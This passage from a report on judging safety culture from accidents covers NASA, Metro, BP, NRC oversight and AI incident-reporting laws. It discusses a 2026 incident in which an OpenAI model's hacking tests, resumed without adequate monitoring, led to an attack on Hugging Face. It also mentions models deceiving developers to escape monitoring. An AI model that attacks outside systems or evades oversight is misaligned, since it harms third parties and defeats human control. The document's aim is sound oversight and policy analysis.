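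Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that NASA built a strong system safety programme after the Apollo fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. By the time of the *Columbia* accident, they write, the programme still had its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or gone to contractors. In Reason's terms, NASA still *had* a safety programme, so an outsider with only an organisation chart could easily have missed the decline.

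I find the board's case persuasive, with two reservations. Vaughan helped write the chapter that compared the accidents, so the two readings are not fully independent, and someone who expects to find a slow drift towards danger can probably find one in the history of most complicated machines. The board also started from two disasters. To know how typical these decisions were, we would need to see how NASA handled other faults in the same years, including the ones managers took seriously.

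How much the word "culture" adds is also debatable. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a volume on the agency's history, La Porte calls culture a "slippery concept" but still finds it useful. Someone could accept all the board's findings about the foam, the requests for pictures and the chain of command without deciding which of these were cultural.

### Strauch's alternative

Barry Strauch of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, would rather investigators did not start from culture. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, Strauch (2015) concludes that the research gives reasons to think investigators neither can nor should examine safety culture.

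His first reason is that safety culture has no agreed definition. There is also no good way to measure it after an accident. Questionnaires mostly record attitudes, which an accident is likely to change. Observing an organisation from the inside works better but takes longer than an accident investigator has. Strauch describes a researcher who spent two years as a temporary worker at a grain company, where the men ignored or openly challenged the safety specialist at monthly meetings.

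Even a correct finding about culture may not explain the accident. Other things might have kept the operation safe even if managers cared little about safety, so an investigator has to connect the managers' attitude to the accident. Strauch also asks how far investigators should blame a company for missing a risk that few of its competitors had recognised. The same question arises about AI labs, several of which ran hacking tests in 2026 without adequate monitoring.

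He proposes four steps instead:

1. Find factors that investigators can identify and assess, such as a repair that did not work.
2. Decide whether they were organisational. This requires that several people were acting in their official roles, under conditions that the organisation had created.
3. Ask whether the accident would have happened without them.
4. Decide whether the organisation was responsible, because its managers ignored information they had, ignored something self-evident or failed to act when they should have.

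Strauch's main example is a collision on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009, when a train running under automatic control hit a stationary train. The crash killed nine people and injured 52. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the control system signalled the moving train to proceed.

The Metro had several warnings. About five years before the crash, a similar failure let two trains come dangerously close before an operator braked. The Metro then began upgrading its signalling in stages. Six months before the crash, staff tested the circuit at the site and found it failing. They replaced components four months later and did more work six days before the crash, but the circuit was still unreliable both times. Managers never ordered trains to slow down there. Officials had also classed track circuit alarms in the control centre as needing no specific response.

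The NTSB concluded that many managers tended to tolerate malfunctions, probably because the system had worked well in the past. That is effectively a conclusion about culture, and Strauch thinks it described the Metro's culture better than a direct assessment could have. So despite his objection, he lets investigators infer something about culture from decisions, provided that they first establish the decisions and connect them to the accident.

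His other example is a spy case, not an accident. For years the FBI looked only among CIA staff for a spy who was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. The spy was Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. An FBI agent had reported finding thousands of dollars in cash in Hanssen's bedroom, and nobody followed it up. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed decisions made over a long period by many employees, from line staff to directors. Because the FBI had so many separate chances to notice, the case for a widespread problem doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a single event.

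OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July fits Strauch's third step well, because the attack on Hugging Face came from those resumed tests. It fits the fourth fairly well, since staff already knew an intruder had taken over the package server. The second step is harder to apply because OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, so outsiders can't tell whether several people were following the company's normal way of working or one manager made a bad decision.

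The drawback of Strauch's caution is that a list of separate shortcomings can hide what they have in common. If the Metro had only repaired that circuit and rewritten the alarm instructions, managers might have gone on tolerating faults in its brakes or doors. The NTSB's remark about tolerance would lead someone to check the brakes and doors too.

### When the accident is the only evidence

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Setting culture apart* (Myers, Nyce and Dekker, 2014). They argue that researchers often define culture so broadly that they can't separate it from the outcomes it is supposed to cause. For example, someone might say that a lab's staff ignored an alert because its safety culture was poor, and then cite the ignored alert as proof of the poor culture, so that nothing that happened could count against the explanation.

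They trace the problem to definitions such as "the way we do things around here". That phrase could cover behaviour, job descriptions, the chain of command and even technology, so it is hard to say what isn't culture. They would use the word only for shared meanings, norms, beliefs and values, and study the rest separately. For example, a company may appoint safety officers because its leaders believe in safety, or to satisfy a regulator, cut costs or keep staff from leaving.

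Their best example comes from surgery. Some hospitals train junior staff to question the senior surgeon when they see a danger. The training may change what a junior doctor believes, but the doctor still needs letters of recommendation from senior surgeons to advance. If the doctor stays silent during an operation, an investigator who blames culture may order more training, when the real obstacle is the surgeon's power over the doctor's career. Similarly, an engineer at a lab who lets an executive's favourite training run continue may still firmly believe that someone should stop it.

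Myers and colleagues also doubt that culture can be a cause in the natural scientist's sense, and acknowledge that social scientists disagree about this. We can avoid circular reasoning without settling that question if we base the claim about culture on something other than the event it is meant to explain, and then ask what else we would expect to see if the claim were true.

By that standard, the *Columbia* board did fairly well, because it looked beyond the 2003 flight to the history of foam strikes and the comparison with *Challenger*. Its list of cultural traits is easier to criticise because it includes an informal chain of command, which is part of how an organisation works. Calling that cultural leaves open whether NASA needed different beliefs or different reporting lines.

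### How British rail investigators handle it

French and Steel agree with Strauch that investigators should begin with what they can identify and assess. They start with an accident's immediate cause and work outwards, asking which precautions should have controlled the risk, how well the organisation understood that risk, how it checked its precautions and what it had learned from earlier events. They ask about attitudes and behaviour last.

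They also set out what each kind of evidence is worth. The table gives a selection in simplified form.

| Evidence | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Gaps in the planned precautions | They don't establish what staff actually did |
| Audits from before the accident | What managers knew about weaknesses | The auditing may have been part of the problem |
| Minutes and letters | How much importance managers gave to safety | They record only some of the conversations |
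| Maintenance records | How staff applied procedures in practice | A ticked box doesn't prove that anyone did the work |
| Interviews with senior managers | Whether they understood the risk | Managers also represent the company's interests |
| Interviews with other staff | Causes, attitudes and habits | Answers depend on how well people get on with their managers |
| Surveys after the accident | Some indication of earlier attitudes | The accident affects the answers |

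Every kind of evidence in the table has a serious weakness, so French and Steel look for corroboration. They advise against drawing broad conclusions from a single uncorroborated interview. They also warn that repeated rule-breaking may reflect a weak culture, staff who lack the necessary skills, or procedures that nobody could follow and still do the job.

The investigation of the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England shows that investigators can address an organisation's failings without judging its culture. A passenger train came off the rails at high speed after a set of points failed. The investigators made 29 recommendations, nearly half of them about how the company managed risk. The company then began recording early signs of trouble, such as loose bolts and cracked fastenings. It also made one senior engineer responsible for everything within a set of points, where track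 and signalling meet. These changes were worthwhile without anyone having to establish what the company's staff believed about safety.

The circular reasoning that worries Dekker and his colleagues appears even here. French and Steel list signs that a company's safety management contributed to an accident. One is that the company's safety culture created the conditions for the accident. That can't serve as a sign, because it is the conclusion an investigator would be trying to reach.

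Another problem is that two careful investigators can read the same accident differently. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The air traffic controller was working alone, with some of his equipment down for maintenance. The German investigators examined staffing, workload, training and the company's safety culture, among other things. Two years later, Johnson reviewed their report and made 17 additional recommendations. He thought the investigators had paid too little attention to the company's failure to assess the risks of the maintenance work. He also found that their causal analysis did not support two of their own recommendations.

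Both readings blamed the organisation, but they point to different priorities from the same facts. Staff shortages suggest a company that was saving money, while a missing risk assessment suggests one that did not see the danger. French and Steel mention Sagan's proposal that several teams analyse an accident separately and then compare their results. A conclusion about culture would be more credible if two or three teams had reached it independently.

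### One team or the whole company

French and Steel warn that a fault in one part of a company's safety management doesn't mean that all of it is faulty, and that exaggerated claims damage an investigator's credibility. They would recommend sweeping changes only with evidence of a major structural flaw or of a weak culture throughout the organisation. They say attitudes and habits can differ greatly between parts of the same organisation. Glendon and Stanton write that researchers who see culture as a tool of top management tend to treat it as uniform, while those who study how staff make sense of their work allow for subcultures.

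An accident is also a poor way to choose which team to study. Suppose a lab has ten teams that do similar work. Seven handle alerts well, and three handle them badly and are each three times as likely to have an incident. If there is one incident, the chance that it happened in one of those three teams is 9 in 16, or about 56%. An investigator who assumed that the team was typical would therefore, more often than not, judge the lab by a bad team even though most of its teams are good.

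Apparent differences between teams can mislead too. Myers and colleagues point out that staff in an operating theatre work one way for one surgeon and another way for the next. They may be obeying whoever is in charge that day, with no change in what they believe. If a bad habit at a lab disappeared when the team got a new manager, the previous manager was probably the cause, but if it survived several managers, it is more likely to be shared by the team.

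These are reasons for investigators to look at other teams before generalising, as the panel on BP's refineries did, but not to dismiss a finding about one team. If a lab's only careless team tests its most dangerous models, the lab has a serious problem even if the other nine teams are careful.

### Surveys that disagreed with investigations

To check whether investigators read culture correctly, we would need a separate measure we could trust. French and Steel quote the IAEA as saying that no composite measure of safety culture exists and that one probably never will. The nearest available substitute is a survey taken before the accident, when hindsight could not have influenced the answers.

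In 2004, Statoil lost control of a well at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, and gas escaped beneath the platform. The incident came close to being a disaster. In *Assessing safety culture*, Stian Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of the platform's safety culture with the reports of two investigations into the incident.

According to Strauch's summary, the survey had indicated that staff followed procedures and reported incidents, but the investigation found that they did both considerably less than the survey had suggested. Strauch also mentions a second questionnaire after the incident and interviews with more than 150 workers. Antonsen suggested that staff might have become complacent, which would have given them a blind spot. A questionnaire is a poor way to find a blind spot because the people answering it share it.

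The incident gave mixed evidence about the people involved. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) argue that a business culture that put performance first created the conditions that led to the blowout, but they credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. Someone who studied only the planning of the work would have thought much less of the people involved than someone who studied only the rescue.

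*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) repeated the comparison with a more detailed survey. The researchers surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force in September 2013. That October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing after a training mission. A separate committee investigated the accident, and the researchers took no part in the investigation.

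The survey had 28 items. For each, respondents read five descriptions in random order and picked the one that best fitted their squadron. The descriptions represented the rungs of a "culture ladder", from pathological (nobody cares as long as they don't get caught) through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative, where safety is part of everything people do. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied. The researchers then matched each of the committee's findings, where they could, to a topic and a rung.

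| Topic | Survey before the accident | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 63% said crews were trusted to recognise when a rule might not fit | The crew used non-standard radio calls and turned left without clearance from the loadmaster |
| Openness | 50% said sharing mistakes was standard practice | The co-pilot noticed the light post but did not mention it |
| Limits | 73% said watching each other for stress or fatigue was part of the job | Several distractions, including an irritated ground marshaller, reduced the crew's awareness |
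| Learning | 39% said nothing changed after a safety report, but on another item 44% said reports went round to share the lessons | A helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier |

On most topics, the survey results indicated a more mature culture than the researchers saw in the committee's findings. They concluded that the survey had little predictive value, and that this value was inverse, because features rated as mature turned out to be causes of the accident.

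The second part of that conclusion goes too far, because researchers would have to compare many squadrons to find out whether high scores predict accidents. Some of the survey's results also fit what happened. The results on learning were mixed, but the most common answer to one of the two items was that nothing changed after a safety report, which fits with the earlier accident. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said that everyone could make their own judgement about safety and act on it. The crew did that when they rejected a parking spot they thought was too tight, although they then hit the post on the way to another spot.

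The matching also made the contrast look sharper than it was. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues put the co-pilot's irritation with the marshaller on the pathological rung, although a co-pilot in even the best squadron might get annoyed. They put a statement that the air force must comply with military aviation requirements on the calculative rung, although a legal obligation isn't evidence of the squadron's culture.

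There are several ways to explain the disagreement in both studies:

- The survey may have been wrong. People tend to see their own workplace in a good light, and those who bother to reply may care more about safety than those who don't.
- The investigation may have been biased. The committee knew about the light post from the start, so a co-pilot's silence about it looked like a failure. On a hundred other evenings, the same silence would have looked like good judgement about what was worth mentioning.
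- Both may have been wrong, with the true state of the squadron somewhere in between.

Both may even have been right. Suppose crews mention nearby obstacles 98% of the time, and can hit one only when nobody mentions it. Staff would be correct to describe themselves as open, but investigators would find after every collision that the crew had kept quiet.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues follow Antonsen in trusting the investigation more, because investigators are thorough and have nothing to gain from describing behaviour as better or worse than it was, and the organisation badly wants to know the cause. This answers the worry about flattery well, but it doesn't deal with hindsight, which affects even investigators with no stake in the result. A better test would be to give the committee recordings of 20 taxiing helicopters, only one of which was about to hit something, and see whether it found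 fewer faults in the other 19.

Other evidence suggests that surveys miss things. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's national rail administration in 2010, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. Neither method was an accident investigation, so an investigator's hindsight can't explain the difference.

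Surveys do have some value, though. Strauch describes a 2014 study by Morrow and colleagues, who compared questionnaire results at American nuclear plants with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspection findings. Plants with better scores had moderately fewer problems. That comparison covered many plants, whereas Antonsen and the Dutch researchers each studied one site and one incident. A survey can be mildly informative on average and still be badly wrong about a particular platform or squadron.

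### Do injuries predict climate, or climate injuries?

Reading culture from an accident means reasoning backwards from an event to the conditions before it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar problem in many earlier studies of whether a good safety climate prevents injuries. Researchers often asked staff about the climate after counting injuries that had already happened. The paper argues that such studies instead measured how injuries affect climate.

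They therefore sorted the studies by whether the injuries or the climate survey came first. For whole work groups or organisations, injuries came first in 10 results and the survey in 11. The average correlation was −0.29 when injuries came first and −0.24 when the survey did, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. Results also varied so much between studies that in some settings there may be no relationship.

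Neither correlation is strong. If injuries and climate both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.29 would mean that a group with a worse injury record than most had about a 59% chance of also having a worse climate than most, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The injury records in these studies covered 16 months on average, and a single injury would normally be weaker evidence. The studies also concerned workplace injuries, many of them minor, so the figures may not apply to rare disasters or to escaped AI models.

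Injuries most likely predict climate because staff change their minds after seeing a colleague get hurt. This makes any survey that a lab runs after an incident harder to interpret. If staff at OpenAI had rated safety poorly in August 2026, some would have been reporting problems they had known about for years, and others would have been reacting to the July incident. A survey from June would have avoided this problem, though it might have had the same blind spots as the one on Snorre Alpha.

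Staff views of how committed managers were to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and no other part of safety climate was consistently linked to later injuries across studies. Questions about how dangerous the job was exaggerated the link between past injuries and climate, because dangerous work causes injuries even under careful managers. A lab that wanted an early warning could regularly ask its staff whether they expected managers to accept a delay for safety. Asking whether the work felt risky would be much less informative, since testing how well a model can hack is risky at any lab.

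## When do regulators treat an incident as evidence about culture?

Established regulators rarely judge a company's culture from an incident alone. They use the incident as a reason to gather more evidence, often from places where nothing has gone wrong. US authorities did this after an explosion at an oil refinery in 2005, and the US nuclear regulator has a permanent system for doing so. AI has nothing comparable yet, although several laws and codes now require labs to report some incidents.

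### One explosion, five refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August, while still investigating the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued an urgent recommendation for an independent panel to examine BP. According to *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011), the panel was to look at the company's safety management, corporate oversight and culture, but only as they affected process safety. Process safety means keeping dangerous chemicals under control, as opposed to preventing falls and other everyday injuries.

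This division of work was sensible because the board could concentrate on one explosion while the panel studied the rest of the company, so nobody had to assume that Texas City was typical.

The panel had 11 members and was led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included a union safety official who had worked at a chemical plant in Texas City, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Nancy Leveson, who had also advised the *Columbia* investigation. They conducted interviews, visited refineries, ran a survey and read company documents. BP paid for the work and could comment on the facts in the draft, but the panel wrote in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) that it alone was responsible for the final content. The outside investigators at OpenAI had less control over their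 report, because the company could cut non-public information from it.

The panel published its 374-page report in January 2007. *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) says that some refineries were far better than others at promoting process safety, but all five had significant problems with their process safety culture. Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries* quotes the panel's finding that every site had instances of "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices". The refineries were in five different states (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*), which makes a purely local explanation less likely.

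The panel also found a company-level mistake that an investigation of the explosion might have missed. Izundu reports that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and wrongly took this to mean that its process safety was acceptable too. A refinery can prevent most falls and cuts while its pressure valves deteriorate. Managers who watched the injury rate would have seen steady improvement in the years before the explosion.

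The other four refineries are the most valuable part of this evidence, because the panel didn't choose them for having had an explosion. How much they add depends on how common such problems were elsewhere. If 30% of all refineries had problems this serious, and the sites were unrelated, the chance of finding them at all four would be less than 1%. A company-wide cause would then be a much better explanation than chance. But if 80% of refineries had them, the probability would be 41%, and BP might have been typical. The panel did not study BP's competitors, and it wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. Its findings are therefore much better evidence of BP's usual practices than of BP being worse than other companies.

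Baker and colleagues also warned that a period without accidents does not necessarily mean that all is well, and that it can make people complacent.

### How the nuclear regulator looks for a pattern

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to notice cultural problems before a disaster. Its current approach grew out of the 2002 discovery of serious damage to the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant. According to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), the commissioners rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it. They told staff to rely on inspectors' observations and not to survey plant employees.

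The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual that it revised in May.

1. An inspector finds a shortcoming that is more than minor and rates its significance as Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high).
2. The inspector tags the finding with the area that best describes its main cause. Human performance covers things like ignoring a procedure. Problem identification and resolution covers faults that staff missed or failed to fix. The third area, a safety-conscious work environment, is about whether people feel free to raise concerns.
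3. Twice a year, the NRC counts each site's tags over the previous 12 months. Twenty findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, make a "cross-cutting theme".
4. If the same theme appears in three consecutive reviews, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue", which is a formal notice of concern.
5. If the issue is still there in the second consecutive letter to the operator, the NRC may ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture.

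Successive reviews overlap by six months, so three of them cover two years. A plant therefore needs at least 40 human-performance findings in two years before the NRC opens an issue in that area. The standard is much lower for findings that employees are afraid to speak up. One of these is enough for a theme if it affected more than one person, and so is an NRC letter warning that staff may be reluctant to raise concerns. Edmondson's hospital study supports this difference, because other problems go uncounted when staff don't report them.

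Severe findings at a plant can also lead to an assessment of its safety culture. After one Yellow finding, the operator has to consider whether its culture contributed, and the NRC may request an independent assessment if NRC inspectors find a cultural cause that the operator missed. After one Red finding or several Yellow ones, the NRC expects a third party to assess the culture. The NRC also does its own assessment, unless it has checked the third party's methods and work and decided to use the results.

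"Independent" and "third-party" have different meanings here. An independent assessor may work for the same company, for example at another plant, but must have no authority over or responsibility for the areas under review. A third-party assessor must come from outside the company. The internal group of safety leaders that oversaw OpenAI's investigation might not meet even the definition of independent.

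One very serious finding can lead to a culture assessment, but it doesn't decide the result. The NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) states that tags and cross-cutting issues may indicate a degraded culture, but that the agency bases its conclusions on assessments by qualified staff.

If these rules had applied to the Hugging Face incident, an inspector might have tagged the decision on 27 June to let the run continue as a failure to resolve a known problem, and the restart on 7 July as a failure of human performance. (The NRC describes it as good practice to establish that an action is safe before proceeding, instead of requiring proof that it is unsafe before stopping.) Two tags would be far too few to make a theme. But the attack might still have been severe enough for a Red rating, and an outside team would then have examined OpenAI's culture without having to prove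 a pattern first.

### Does counting findings work?

McKenna's team at the NRC used data from 2007 to 2021 to test whether the tags predict a need for increased oversight at plants under only routine oversight. Among plants with 14 or more human-performance tags in a year, 42% needed increased oversight the next year, compared with 18% of the others. For problem identification and resolution, with a cut-off of six tags, the figures were 43% and 17%.

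That is useful, but weaker than it may sound, because more than half of the plants with many tags did not get worse. Those plants were roughly the worst tenth, which implies that plants that later got worse were about three times as likely to be in that group as plants that did not. So a whole year of inspections, with at least 14 findings, had a likelihood ratio of about 3. The invented example of a single lab incident had a ratio of 2.7, which now looks rather high for one incident.

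The comparison may also be partly circular, since the same agency recorded the tags and decided which plants needed more oversight. Inspectors who distrust a plant may look harder and find more problems of every kind. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) cites a result less exposed to this problem: plants that reached a theme were nearly twice as likely to have a "precursor" within the next year, meaning an event that could have been a step towards reactor damage.

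The larger weakness is that the system rarely leads to a formal notice. Between 2015 and 2025, plants crossed the thresholds for a whole area 12 times, but the NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues. An earlier rule, which required only four findings with the same narrow cause, would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting just one review. Gavrilas concludes that operators are correcting themselves, but some NRC inspectors think the thresholds are too high.

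McKenna's review gives a reason to agree with the inspectors. The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC had changed how it screened them. A plant that would once have had 20 findings might have had five, even if everyone there behaved the same way. The thresholds of 20 and 12 came from an analysis of data from 2009 to 2013, before the decline.

The review also examined the five plants that had fallen into the second-worst category since 2006. Weaknesses in culture had contributed to every decline, and the early-warning system had not led to meaningful action in time. Some declines had looked sudden, but the reviewers found that the signs were apparent "in hindsight", a judgment that hindsight bias may have affected.

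Even the NRC makes little use of single events as evidence about culture. When something goes wrong at a plant, it may send a special team that is instructed to consider culture. McKenna's team found no documented case in which one of these NRC teams had examined how the plant's overall culture affected the event. The NRC teams concentrated on technical facts and tagged any shortcomings they found.

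The system is becoming less sensitive. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) sets out several changes that the commissioners approved in January 2026. Inspectors now choose among three broad areas instead of 23 narrow causes, which should reduce arguments about labels but will give operators less idea of what to fix. Several White findings together can no longer raise the level of oversight, although McKenna's team had warned that an earlier relaxation of the same rule left a gap in the oversight of culture. The commissioners also told staff to re-examine the thresholds for themes, but the manual published in May still used 20 and 12.

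In March, the NRC approved an overhaul that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). If findings fell in proportion, a plant with 20 findings would instead have about 12, and it would no longer have a theme. The NRC's chairman said the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety. That may be true, but a drop in findings will no longer be good evidence of safety.

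### What the AI rules ask for

No AI regulator has inspectors who work at a lab all year, whereas every American nuclear site has at least two. Existing AI rules rely mostly on what labs report about themselves.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadline for a first report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

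| Rule | What an incident report covers | Other possible evidence about culture |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use | Protection for safety staff who report serious dangers, an anonymous internal channel, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | No whistleblower protection of its own |
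| EU Code of Practice | The chain of events, a root-cause analysis, and related patterns such as near misses | A commitment to a healthy risk culture, and protection for staff who go to the authorities |

A report under either state law is evidence of an event and little else. A lab could describe the Hugging Face attack accurately in a paragraph without mentioning that anyone had seen a warning. The lab probably wouldn't have to report the attack at all. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

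SB 53's whistleblower rules are a more promising source of evidence about habits, because an employee can describe what managers usually do, including on days when nothing goes wrong. But the law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the package server might see just as much and have less protection. Larger developers must also let staff report anonymously and update them on their reports. The law does not require labs to send these reports to the state, but a regulator that could read a year of them, with the replies, would learn how often managers act on warnings, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about OpenAI.

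The EU Code goes furthest, with a root-cause analysis that covers what the model did, what led it to do so and which safeguards failed. That would include OpenAI's missing monitors, but not necessarily who approved the restart on 7 July or why. Near misses are more useful for studying a lab's habits, because the lab has to keep looking for them.

The Code's section on risk culture asks companies to let staff challenge decisions about severe risks. Its examples of success include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. The surveys would measure climate, with the same blind spots as the Dutch helicopter squadron's survey. Records of what managers did with each report would be much better evidence of culture. Because these are only examples, a company could choose the survey and skip the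 records.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress. The bill built on a draft from June, so it wasn't simply a reaction to the incident. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, lists independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would receive the incident reports and license the outside auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

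The audits could produce evidence of habits if auditors sampled ordinary decisions, for example by picking 50 alerts from the past year and checking what staff did with each one. An auditor who only confirmed that a framework existed and that someone had signed it would learn nothing about culture. The bill leaves much of the detail on licensing and oversight to rules that the under secretary would write within 180 days.

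*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the bill would also replace California's and New York's rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal ones. It criticises the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Members of the public could submit incident reports in confidence, but an employee who did so would get no new protection against dismissal. That looks like a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI in October.

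LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. PYMNTS reports that a separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. That bill could therefore cover an escape that hurt nobody.

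### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The strongest official inquiry so far comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and has no special responsibility for AI safety. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received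 similar demands.

These powers matter because a company can contest a subpoena but can't simply exclude management from its scope. The terms of the August investigation did exclude management. The FTC could ask for the old on-call instructions, the approval for the restart and the emails in which executives answered employees' concerns about monitoring, all of which date from before OpenAI discovered the attack.

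The FTC, however, is asking whether the companies misled or harmed consumers. The marketing materials would let it compare what a lab told customers about safety with what its staff did, the kind of comparison Schein recommended. But a lab that never promised to monitor its tests might pass easily. The inquiry could also end in a settlement without any public account of how the companies made decisions.

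By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have published a finding on the Hugging Face incident.

### Punishing incidents and punishing silence

One objection to these inquiries is that they may discourage labs from reporting problems. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, makes this argument in Buie-Moltz's article *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. He thinks policy should aim above all for rapid disclosure and shared repairs, and that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

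His colleague Chris Parker replies with the example of product recalls. Carmakers sometimes discover faults that neither customers nor regulators can see. They need a reason to report these faults, but they also need to expect consequences if they don't act.

The two positions are compatible if the penalty is for concealment, but the penalty may have to be large. For example, announcing an incident might cost a lab $20 million in lost business, while outsiders might have a 10% chance of discovering it if the lab says nothing. If the lab hid the incident and was caught, it would lose the same $20 million and pay a fine, so disclosing would make financial sense only if the fine exceeded $180 million. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. California lets labs report in confidence, which lowers the cost of reporting, but a $1 million fine would do little to deter a large lab from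 hiding an incident.

Raising the chance of discovery works better than raising the fine. If whistleblowers and auditors raised that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Protecting whistleblowers therefore gives managers a reason to disclose what they know, as well as providing evidence about culture.

A penalty for concealment can't make a lab report something it never noticed, and might discourage the lab from looking. The NRC has partly addressed this problem. Since May, it no longer counts a White finding towards a higher level of oversight if the operator identified it, though inspectors still check the repair. Gavrilas estimates that operators had identified about 20% of White findings themselves over the previous decade. She also acknowledges that the change could hide a plant's decline, and that operators and inspectors may argue over who deserves credit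 for identifying a finding.

A similar rule for AI labs would have to distinguish problems that a lab found by looking for them from problems that came to light without a search. Anthropic would get some credit for finding the break-ins in its old transcripts, while OpenAI would get very little for announcing its part in an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.
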